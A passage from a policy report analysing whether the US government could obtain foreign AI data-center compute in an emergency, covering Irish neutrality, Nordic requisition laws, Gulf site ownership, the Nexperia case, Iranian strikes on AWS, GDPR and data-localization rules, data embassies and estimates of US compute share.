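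An Irish customer or campaigner would therefore struggle to stop compute work on neutrality grounds alone. But the enemy might act without waiting for a court ruling. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, if a neutral state fails to end hostile operations from its territory, the injured state may take the steps needed to counter them. The law of armed conflict also permits an attack on a civilian building if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A host that accepts sensitive American work could therefore make a commercial site a target.

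### Requisition and preparedness law in the Nordic states

Norway, Sweden and Finland planned for invasion during the Cold War, and their governments have standing powers that Ireland would have to create. None of the main statutes mentions AI compute, so whether they cover it depends on how their older terms for property and services are interpreted.

| | Norway | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
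| Main laws | Military Requisitions Act (1951); Business Preparedness Act (2011) | Requisition Act, or *förfogandelagen* (1978) | Emergency Powers Act (2011) |
| When they apply | Requisition for the armed forces in war or when war threatens; supply measures also in peacetime crises | In war, or by government decision when war threatens or a war abroad causes extraordinary conditions | In declared emergency conditions, which can include grave threats to critical infrastructure |
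| Best argument for covering compute | The property of a data center in war; its services in a supply crisis | The use of property, and work by its owner | Orders to keep information and communication systems working |

Under the Swedish Act, authorities can take the use of property and require owners of certain businesses to perform services for the country's defense or essential supply. The power over services is particularly useful for compute, because Sweden could order an operator to run the programs instead of taking over machines its officials can't log in to. But the Act applies only in response to a war, a danger of war or the effects of a war, so a large criminal attack in peacetime would not be enough.

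Norway's government could try to use the Business Preparedness Act, which lets it direct scarce goods and services during a supply crisis, including in peacetime. A sudden shortage of computing capacity could count as such a crisis. Since January 2025, data center operators in Norway have also had to meet security and preparedness requirements and register with the communications authority, so officials can at least find out quickly whom to contact.

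Norway's power to refuse is broader than its power to requisition. Under section 2-5 of the Security Act, the government can take any decision needed to stop an activity that poses a more than negligible risk to national security, even if other laws allow the activity. In March 2021 it used the Act to stop the British company Rolls-Royce from selling an engine factory in Bergen to a Russian-controlled group. If an American company tried to do secret government work, such as patching American software, on chips it rents in Norway, ministers could use section 2-5 to stop it, but they would have to explain how the work endangers Norway.

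Finland could use emergency powers without being at war, because its parliament widened the definition of emergency conditions in 2022 to cover hybrid threats, which combine methods such as cyberattacks and sabotage. The government and the president must jointly find that emergency conditions exist, and parliament reviews each decree that brings powers into use. This can happen within days, as in March 2020, when the government declared emergency conditions over Covid-19 on a Monday and the first powers took effect that Wednesday.

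The Finnish powers over information systems would be easier to use to keep a data center serving Finnish hospitals than to give American defenders access to its chips. Similar limits apply in the other two countries, whose legislatures wrote these laws to meet national needs. A minister who wanted to help the United States would have to show that the work also protected people at home. That claim is reasonable for widely used software, because a flaw in an operating system affects users in both countries. It would be much less plausible for software that only the US Army uses.

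Many governments also classify data centers as critical infrastructure, which, according to Mondaq, imposes stricter resilience and reporting duties on operators. These duties mostly protect service to existing customers and don't authorize a minister to give the machines to someone else.

### What NATO membership does and does not oblige

Norway has been a NATO member since 1949, Finland since 2023 and Sweden since 2024, so they could not easily cite neutrality to refuse help if another state attacked the United States. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits each member to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could qualify.

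But Article 5 requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". Norway could choose whether to meet that duty by sending cyber specialists, sharing intelligence or lending 60,000 H100-equivalents. The members would also have to agree that a cyberattack amounted to an armed attack, which might take longer than 72 hours if nobody was sure who had launched it.

Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits the allies to build up their capacity to resist attack through self-help and mutual aid. It is a sensible basis for planning to share compute, but it sets no amount and gives no member a right to use another's machines. The United States has defense cooperation agreements with all three Nordic countries that give its forces access to named bases and other military areas. The agreements don't list any commercial data centers, though a government could negotiate to add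 one.

Article 5 does not cover every American war. Article 6 limits it to attacks in Europe, North America and nearby areas, so Iranian attacks on American bases in the Gulf in 2026 did not oblige Sweden to help. If Sweden stayed out of such a war, it would face much the same questions about neutrality as Ireland.

### Who owns, hosts and operates the Gulf sites

In the Gulf, the owner of a large AI site and its host government are often nearly the same party. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Emirati AI company behind Stargate UAE, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 is paying for the buildings. The partners announced in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance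 Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site.

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. At the Abilene site's ratio of about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, those 200 megawatts would provide roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the patching example needs.

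Humain is Saudi Arabia's national AI company. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco finished buying 49 percent of it, and the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, kept 51 percent, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and Humain. The company aims to have 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030, but most of that hasn't been built yet.

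Humain doesn't run everything it helps to build. At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, the Saudi developer DataVolt will own and operate the data center. Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to rent up to half of the first 100 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain also plans 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client, and Elon Musk announced in November 2025 that xAI would develop a much larger site with Humain, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

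| Project | Local owner or developer | Operator | Main user | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | First 200 MW due in 2026, 1 GW planned |
| Oxagon | DataVolt, with Humain | DataVolt | Nebius, for up to 50 MW | First capacity due in late 2027 |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | Humain | Humain's cloud business, for the first part | Cloud customers and an American client | 14 MW due in late 2026, 70 MW from mid-2027 |
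| xAI project | Humain, with xAI | Not announced | xAI | 500 MW planned |

The chance that an American order would work therefore varies greatly by site. At Stargate UAE, Washington could send the order to OpenAI and Oracle, which should have the administrative access. At Oxagon, neither the operator nor the first tenant has an American parent, so Washington would have to rely on the terms attached to the chips. It could obtain the American client's 50 megawatts through an order to the tenant, as in the invented Norwegian case. Humain's 14 megawatts of early capacity would amount to only about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

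Both host states protect property in law. Article 21 of the UAE's constitution allows the state to take private property only for the public benefit, under a law and with fair compensation. Article 18 of Saudi Arabia's 1992 Basic Law is similar. In an emergency, the UAE can declare martial law by decree with the approval of its Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates. Article 62 of the Saudi Basic Law lets the king take urgent measures against a danger to the kingdom's security or interests.

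These powers are broader and easier to use than Ireland's, since no elected parliament has to pass an emergency law first. The government may not need them, because Sheikh Tahnoun both controls G42 and heads national security, and could instruct the company himself. He could also use the campus's electricity supply as leverage, since at full capacity the Abu Dhabi site could draw as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

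The same concentration of power makes consent quicker to obtain. In Abu Dhabi, one phone call could settle the positions of both the host government and the chip owner, leaving mainly the displaced customers to deal with, whereas an operator in Dublin might need a minister, a parliament and several hundred customers to agree.

### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government used an old emergency law against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that car manufacturers need in huge numbers. The government feared that the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe.

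On September 30 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no government had used before. For up to a year, Nexperia and its subsidiaries worldwide could not move assets, technology or staff without his permission. He did not seize the company, and production could continue. Over the following week a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares under a custodian's control.

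China retaliated on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 percent of the chips the company made in Europe. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its workers they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after China began allowing exports again, but the court's measures remained in force.

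The Dutch government gained control of the headquarters within days by using the 1952 Act, which it had never used before. A host state with such a law can therefore stop a foreign owner from directing a local company. If an American parent told its Dutch subsidiary to displace customers, the government could issue a similar order. It would be harder for the government to use the Act to claim compute for itself, because Parliament wrote it for goods and computing time is a service.

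The behavior of Nexperia's Chinese unit is just as relevant to Washington. The Dutch order bound the group's subsidiaries worldwide, but it had little effect on the factory in Dongguan, whose managers and workers answered to another government. A cloud company in Seattle has far more remote control over a cloud region abroad than Nexperia's managers in Nijmegen had over the factory, which needed workers on site to run its packaging lines.

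The dispute also involved American pressure. Court records showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid American export restrictions on its Chinese owner. The Dutch government said it had made its own decision. Both accounts can be true, and they suggest that a host may be more willing to act against a Chinese owner when the US encourages it than against an American owner on the US government's behalf.

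### Israeli military data in Dutch and Irish data centers

In August 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with a smaller amount in Ireland.

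Microsoft's customer had been doing military work in two European countries, one of them neutral, with no public sign that either host government knew what the work was. Even Microsoft said it had learned important facts from the press. Its investigators relied on the company's own business records because Microsoft respects customers' privacy by not reading their content.

The *Guardian* later reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the European Union within days of the first article, before any decision was made. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry because the unit had broken the company's terms of service. In December, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft.

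An Irish minister can't forbid computing work that nobody in the Irish government has noticed, and an operator may know little more than how many chips a customer is using. Ten days of patching on 100,000 chips could be over before a regulator began to investigate. But the displaced customers would notice at once and would probably complain to the press and the government.

The episode is much weaker evidence of what a host government could do if it tried, because neither host government ordered the work to stop. The main dispute was also about recordings that one customer stored on capacity it had paid for, whereas a US emergency order would displace other customers. That would give the host government its own grounds for complaint, and the displaced customers could bring the complaint to it.

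### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

The UAE and Bahrain failed to keep Iranian drones away from Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers on March 1, 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. According to the Uptime Institute, a data-center research firm cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

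AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers that are supposed to fail independently. The attack knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, so customers who had spread their systems over two zones could lose both. The outages disrupted banks, payment services, food delivery and business software.

| Date | Bahrain | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2026 | Damage in the first zone | Two of three zones offline |
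| April | Second zone disrupted, whole region unavailable | Region still disrupted |
| September 15 | AWS gives up on restoring the region's remaining data | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone; recovery continues in the others |
| Next update | Early 2027 | "In the coming months" |

The September loss came 198 days after the first strike. Customers who had kept data only in the affected places lost it permanently, although AWS said most customers had already moved (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS conceded that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

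A war that creates a need for emergency compute can also reduce the supply. A ten-day emergency order would be no use at a site that is out of service for six months. The strikes also reduced spare capacity elsewhere, because customers whom AWS advised to leave Bahrain had to run their work in other regions, possibly on the same machines that a government wanted to borrow.

The strikes do not show how well a large AI cluster would survive an attack, because they hit general cloud regions and AWS has not said how many AI chips those regions contained or lost. A campus with a million H100-equivalents may be easier to find and more attractive to hit than a dozen scattered buildings, but it is also easier to surround with air defenses.

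A host that accepts American emergency work might increase the risk to its sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military hasn't disclosed whether the damage affected its work. But an attacker that already treats every American cloud company as a target may not care which jobs are running.

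In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that marked Stargate UAE on a map as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. According to people who spoke to Reuters, Emirati officials are now likely to spread the rest of the 5-gigawatt project over several locations, and are considering interceptors, electronic jamming and underground halls. G42 said that work on the campus was proceeding as planned.

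### Why a host might agree anyway

Host governments have practical reasons to agree to emergency requests, whatever their law allows. The Emirates need a continuing supply of American chips, and to get it they promised to invest in US data centers and agreed to cut AI ties with China. Stargate UAE costs about $30 billion, while the ten days of capacity in the patching example are worth $48 million. A government would be rash to risk the whole project's chip supply by refusing a request of that size.

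The Gulf states also rely on American forces for protection, as do the Nordic countries through NATO. Ireland has no fighter jets and depends on friendly neighbors more than its neutrality suggests. Ten large companies, most of them American, pay more than half of its corporation tax. Even if the United States made no threats, an Irish minister would hesitate to obstruct one of those companies during an attack on the United States.

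This dependence makes cooperation likely when a request is small and the host isn't under attack itself, but less likely when the request is larger. Washington can't easily hold up the next shipment to Ireland or Norway, because ordinary buyers there need no license. If the same attack reached Emirati banks, the UAE would need its chips at home, even if it wanted to buy more later.

American protection also gives Washington less leverage than it did. US bases did not stop Iran from hitting data centers in the Gulf, and they were part of the reason Iran attacked the countries that host them. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first administration, had warned about this in June 2025. He suggested that American companies building in the region pay $3 billion a year towards its defense, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej*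 (2025). If the UAE pays for its own interceptors, it may feel less obliged to lend its chips.

Trump came out against building data centers abroad and threatened to tax American companies that do so. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, David Bach, the president of the Swiss business school IMD, calls unpredictable American policy a risk for the Gulf but also a "tremendous opportunity" to attract companies looking for more stable places. A host that wants to attract them has to convince them that it won't hand their machines to the US government on request.

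Speed is a large part of the UAE's appeal to data center customers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a data center there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. In the paper's financial model, a war delay of a year and a half would drop the UAE to fourth among the ten countries compared. The strikes already give customers a reason to stay away, and it would be expensive for the UAE to add the risk of losing capacity in an emergency. The UAE could limit the harm by specifying in customer contracts how much capacity could be taken in an emergency, for how long and at what compensation.

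## Data-sovereignty rules and who may run what where

Even a host government that wants to help may have laws on data sovereignty, a loose term for a country's control over data that is on its territory or about its people. These laws don't necessarily bar a foreign government from using a local data center, though officials may assume they do. It depends on which of three questions a law addresses.

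| Question | Examples of rules | What they mean for the patching work |
|---|---|---|
| Where must data stay? | The UAE's law on health data | Displaced customers may have nowhere to go |
| Who may demand access to data? | GDPR Article 48, Data Act Article 32 | The defenders must not see other customers' files |
| Who may use the machines? | Customer contracts, export licenses, emergency powers | These rules decide whether the defenders get the chips |

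Most data-sovereignty rules protect data that is already at the site. A government that wants to patch software brings its own programs and data and needs only the site's chips, so these rules don't by themselves stop it from running defensive work in a foreign data center. They can, however, make it harder for the operator to displace other customers to make room.

### GDPR Article 48 and Data Act Article 32

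The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, covers both the Norwegian and Irish sites. Under Article 48, European courts and authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign order to "transfer or disclose personal data" only if an international agreement supports it. Without an agreement, a company may still hand over the data if it meets the GDPR's other conditions.

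The European Data Protection Board interprets Article 48 broadly. Its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply the article to requests for any purpose, including national security, and to any way a company could make personal data accessible to a foreign authority. But the article covers only personal data. It would not apply to an order to run patching software on empty machines, because that would not give the US government anyone's data.

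The operator has to erase what its customers left in memory and on local disks before giving American defenders administrative access, because otherwise the defenders could read personal data. Sending the order through the parent company would not solve this. The EDPB considers requests to a parent company to be outside Article 48, but it still treats any flow of personal data from the Irish subsidiary to Seattle as a transfer. The subsidiary would need a legal basis for the transfer, and a foreign government's request isn't one.

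Recital 115 of the GDPR explains why people's data needs protection from foreign laws that claim to apply in Europe, and it says such laws may break international law. An opponent of a US priority order for chips in Dublin could cite the recital, since the order could fit that description. But the recital can't turn a rule about disclosing data into a ban on renting out chips.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has a similar rule for non-personal data, such as readings from factory machines. Article 32, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 32)*, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting such data if that would conflict with EU or national law. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *International governmental access to data* that the rule covers only non-personal data.

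Suppose the attackers had rented machines in the same Dublin data center, and the US government wanted technical logs that contained no personal data. If there were no international agreement and handing over the logs risked breaking Irish law, the cloud company could do so only on three conditions:

- US law requires the order to be specific and to give reasons for its scope.
- A US court can review the company's objection.
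- That court can take into account the interests that European law protects.

Even then, the company could hand over only the minimum data, and it would have to tell the customer first unless secrecy was necessary for law enforcement. None of this applies to an order for chips, because the government isn't asking for data the company holds.

European data law could still apply to the data the defenders upload. If they uploaded patient records to test a patch for hospital software, the Irish subsidiary would be processing personal data for them. It would have to keep the records secure and follow the GDPR's rules when it sent results back to the United States. Source code usually contains little personal data beyond programmers' names, so the defenders could avoid most of these requirements by testing patches on made-up patient records.

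### Localization in the United Arab Emirates

A localization law requires certain data to stay in the country. Under the UAE's Federal Law No. 2 of 2019, health information about services provided in the country may not be stored, processed or transferred outside the UAE unless the authorities have made an exception. A company that breaks this rule faces a fine of up to 700,000 dirhams (about $190,000).

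This law doesn't cover an American program that looks for flaws in hospital software without using Emirati patients' records, and it doesn't restrict who may rent a server in Abu Dhabi. It matters when the American work displaces an Emirati hospital's computing, because the hospital can't simply rent chips in Frankfurt instead. A 2021 ministerial decision lists exceptions, such as telemedicine and samples sent to foreign laboratories. The hospital would have to fit within an exception, get a new one or find available chips elsewhere in the UAE.

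Emirati banks had a similar problem after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) explains that Gulf regulators usually make banks keep customer data in the country, so international banks must duplicate their systems across the region. By March 10, nine days after the first strike, the UAE central bank had issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data abroad. According to Unlock Blockchain, the central bank didn't change its policy permanently, and banks still needed case-by-case approval. Semafor found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf.

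The central bank can therefore waive its rule quickly when it has to, but perhaps not quickly enough for customers who lose their machines with a few hours' notice. The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile service was down for 48 hours that week, though the bank did not give a cause. A regulator might also be less forgiving if the operator had removed the banks from its machines to make room for the American government.

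### A hospital and a bank lose their chips in Dublin

European hospitals and banks can move their work across borders more easily, but EU resilience rules give them other grounds for complaint. The NIS 2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors, classes data-center operators as "essential" entities. They must manage risks to their service, including by planning for continuity, and give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. Senior managers can be personally liable, and operators can't pass these duties on to their tenants, according to Mondaq.

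For banks, the EU also has the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It puts the main duty on the bank, which must have tested plans for losing an important supplier. The bank's contract with a cloud company must name the countries where the company will process its data, and the company must tell the bank before changing them. Neither law guarantees any customer a fixed number of chips, but both make it riskier for an operator to drop a hospital or a bank without warning.

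In the invented Dublin example, the data center has 120,000 H100-equivalents, and the US government wants 100,000 of them. A hospital group uses 400 to help doctors read scans, and a bank uses 1,200 to detect fraudulent payments. The operator could keep both customers on the remaining 20,000, but it evicts them by mistake because both buy their services from software companies and the operator knows only those companies' names.

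The hospital group could rent 400 H100-equivalents in Frankfurt, since the GDPR lets personal data move freely within the EU. Its archive of 2 petabytes can stay in Dublin, because it is on ordinary storage servers, which the defenders don't need. Copying it would take about 44 hours over a 100-gigabit connection. Only new scans have to be sent to Frankfurt, and a scan of 500 megabytes takes about four seconds over a 1-gigabit connection. If the software company already has a working copy of its system in Frankfurt, the service could be back within hours. Otherwise, restoring the service might take days, and doctors would have to read the scans without it.

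After its eviction, the software company might look for capacity in Virginia if every suitable data center in the EU were full. It would then need a legal ground under the GDPR for sending health data to the United States, and the hospitals might refuse the transfer even if it had one.

The bank should recover faster if its plans work. It could switch to an older system that blocks payments according to fixed rules, which would miss some fraud and block some honest customers' payments. If fraud detection counts as a critical function, DORA requires the bank to have a plan for moving it to another supplier. The bank might have to report the outage to the Central Bank of Ireland, and the operator might have to report it under NIS 2. The Irish government could therefore learn of the American work within a day, even if nobody in Washington had told it.

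An order that spared essential services would avoid most of this trouble. The cost depends on how many of the chips such services use:

| Share of the Dublin site that serves protected customers | Capacity left for the defenders | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 percent (this hospital group and bank only) | 118,400 | None |
| 10 percent | 108,000 | None |
| 30 percent | 84,000 | 16,000 |
| 50 percent | 60,000 | 40,000 |

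The operator would need to know who is protected before the order arrives. Software companies could label the work they run for hospitals and banks, but every customer would have a reason to claim the label.

### What the US government may send abroad

The US Defense Department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), require cloud providers to keep "Government data" in the United States or its outlying areas unless it is on the department's own premises. The department revised these rules from February 2026 but kept this requirement almost word for word, as its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* shows.

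The standard DFARS contract clause, *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), defines Government data as any information that the government creates or obtains in its official business. A list of unpatched flaws that military analysts compiled would clearly count. An AI model that a private laboratory trained for its own customers probably wouldn't, so the clause wouldn't stop the laboratory from copying the model to Dublin.

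To sell cloud services to the department, a provider must also have a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) at the right security level. This applies to subcontractors too. In the Norwegian example, the American tenant might already work for the department, but the European company that runs the machines would need an authorization or a waiver.

These rules don't bind civilian agencies. If the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered the capacity, it would follow its own security requirements. That might be simpler for patching hospital software, and a neutral host would more easily accept work ordered by a civilian agency.

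Classification is harder to get around. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), a security guide for the department's cloud users, does not cover work above Secret, which falls under other policies. An intelligence agency that knew of a serious flaw in a common operating system might classify it above Secret. Defenders could still send only the source code and have the AI model find the flaw on its own. The model's output would then be sensitive, but the agency wouldn't have sent any of its secrets to Dublin.

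The model may be the most valuable thing at the site. A thief who copies its weights, the numbers set during training, can run it without paying to train it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. If each copy runs on sixteen H100s, a site with 100,000 H100s holds 6,250 copies. Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt a customer's data to hide it from the operator, but researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated similar protections.

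This worry can be overstated for models already on the market, because developers run them in European data centers to serve customers there. Developers would have better reasons to refuse if the government wanted an unreleased model, or one without the usual restrictions on hacking. In that case, the defenders could run a model whose weights are already public in Dublin and keep the stronger one at home. They would be less able to find difficult flaws, but might still work through many easier ones.

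Most of these limits would not matter if the cloud company moved American customers to Dublin and kept the government's work in Virginia. But those customers would have to accept that Irish courts could reach their files.

### Emergency exceptions

The US government can waive its own rules more easily than anyone can waive the European ones.

| Rule | Who can make an exception | What the exception requires |
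|---|---|---|
| Defense data stays in the United States | The senior official responsible for the system's security risks | Written approval, then written notice to the company |
| The provider needs a DISA authorization | The Defense Department's chief information officer | A waiver |
| Only cleared people see classified information | The head of the agency, or someone the head names | An imminent threat to life, or the defense of the homeland |
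| Emirati bank data stays in the country | The UAE central bank | Approval case by case |
| Emirati health data stays in the country | The health authorities | A formal decision |
| GDPR and Data Act limits on foreign access | No Irish minister | The conditions in the laws themselves |

The DoD text sets no waiting period for the first exception, so officials could approve a Dublin site within hours if they had already assessed its security. If they hadn't, they would have to accept an unknown risk or spend part of the 72 hours on checks. The exception for classified information, which comes from a 2009 executive order, lets officials tell uncleared people what they need to know, but it doesn't declassify the information or make a commercial server hall a suitable place to store it.

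The GDPR has narrow exceptions. One sometimes allows a company to transfer personal data to protect someone's life, and the EDPB accepts that this could occasionally justify answering a foreign request. The exception might cover the records of a few patients in danger, but it would be a poor basis for copying a hospital's whole archive, which the defenders don't need.

### Data embassies

The GDPR and the Data Act limit what a foreign government can demand in Dublin, but they don't stop an Irish court from issuing a search warrant. Police could then seize machines holding the defenders' list of unpatched flaws. A data embassy addresses this risk. It is a data center, or part of one, where the host state agrees that another state's law or immunity protects the data.

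Estonia set up the first data embassy, in Luxembourg, to keep a copy of essential government data abroad in case an attack destroyed the servers at home. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects traditional embassies, but nobody knew whether a court would extend that protection to a rack of servers. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, who says that Estonia didn't want to be the first to find out in court. The two governments therefore signed a treaty in June 2017.

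Under the treaty, no Luxembourg official may enter the premises or access the data without Estonia's approval, according to Euronews (2019). Article 2, as reproduced in *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022), also requires Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition" and to let Estonia's representatives in. Estonia pays an agreed lease cost. But Article 2 doesn't promise any number of chips or any right to more machines in a crisis. Monaco opened an e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

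Bahrain offered something similar to private customers in Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018. Foreign customers can keep data with a cloud provider in Bahrain under the law of their own country, and that country's courts can order the provider to disclose or preserve it. The decree was meant to attract cloud companies by reassuring their foreign customers about Bahraini courts. It could not protect data centers from physical attack, and drones damaged Amazon's data centers in Bahrain in 2026.

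Saudi Arabia has proposed the broadest version. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until May 14. Under the draft, a foreign government would operate a Private Hub by itself, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In the other two kinds, Extended and Virtual Hubs, companies would provide services under foreign law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) notes that the protected sites could host applications, infrastructure and services as well as data. That fits AI computing better than Estonia's backup does.

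The draft also had a commercial purpose. Computer Weekly reported that before Nvidia announced its first large sale to Saudi Arabia in May 2025, some analysts thought embassy status could help the country obtain chips under US export controls. The legislation has moved more slowly than the chip deals. *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (Across Africa News, 2026) reports that the draft was still under review in June 2026.

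| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Bahrain | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty of 2017 | Decree of 2018 | Draft law of 2025 |
| Who benefits | The Estonian government | Foreign cloud customers | Foreign governments and companies |
| Main protection | Local officials can't enter or see the data | The customer's own law governs its data | Foreign law governs the hub or its data |
| Position in 2026 | In use | In force, but the war has badly damaged Amazon's sites | Not yet law in June |
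| Guaranteed computing capacity | None in Article 2 | None | None |

A data embassy would help an American emergency plan mainly by removing the risk of a search or seizure. The host could still cut the power or the network from outside the protected room, although under a treaty like Estonia's this would break its promise to keep the premises working. The guest government would also have to supply the chips, and buying 100,000 H100s would cost far more than renting them for ten days. Buying a few hundred chips for the most sensitive work would be easier to justify, but the rest would still have to come from machines that other customers were using.

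## How much compute a US order could reach: a worked estimate

Foreign machines matter to a US emergency plan only if there are enough of them. Nobody seems to publish a figure for the AI compute that US companies run in other countries, so an estimate has to combine the share of the world's AI compute located in the United States with the share of the rest that US companies operate. Both shares are uncertain, and published figures for the first range from 42 to 93 percent.

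### Why the published shares differ

The lowest figures are for data centers of every kind. Axios (2026) reported an estimate by the Norwegian research firm Rystad Energy that the US had 42 percent of installed capacity in 2025, twice China's share. According to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, the insurer Allianz Trade counted 5,427 American data centers, 45 percent of the world total, but that count treats a small server hall the same as a campus with a million AI chips. Synergy Research Group's 54 percent, which Richardson and colleagues use in their study of foreign data centers, covers hyperscale sites, the very large ones run by companies such as Amazon and Google. Many machines in these counts store files or run websites and would be of little use for running an AI model that looks for flaws in software.

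Counts of AI chips give the United States a larger share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. They link to Epoch AI data that grew out of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Such data can include only the clusters researchers know about. A Federal Reserve (2026) note based on Epoch AI's data treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. If Chinese clusters are missing, the US share is too high.

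The newest count, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, follows chips through trade instead. Customs records suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, gives Epoch AI's yearly figures for the US share as 60 to 63 percent in 2022–24, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Customs records also have gaps, but different ones, so the rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring.

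Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This share includes chips in any country, so a Google cluster in Finland would count as Google's. Its closeness to the 72 percent of compute located in the United States is a coincidence. Epoch AI did not try to establish where each company's chips are. It counts rented machines as belonging to the cloud company rather than the AI laboratory using them, which suits this estimate because the cloud company has administrative access.

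The result also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. The American share therefore looks smaller in gigawatts.

| Count | What it covers | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | Capacity of all data centers, 2025 | 42% |
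| Allianz Trade | Number of data centers | 45% |
| Synergy Research Group | Capacity of hyperscale data centers, 2025 | 54% |
| Epoch AI, by owner | AI compute that five US companies own, end of 2025 | 71% |
| Epoch AI, by trade records | AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Known advanced AI clusters, May 2025 | Almost 75% |

For the patching work, the last two rows are the best guide to location, but labels need checking. The headline of TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* refers to AI data centers, but the article counts regional markets for hyperscale data centers of all kinds.

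### The 93 percent figure

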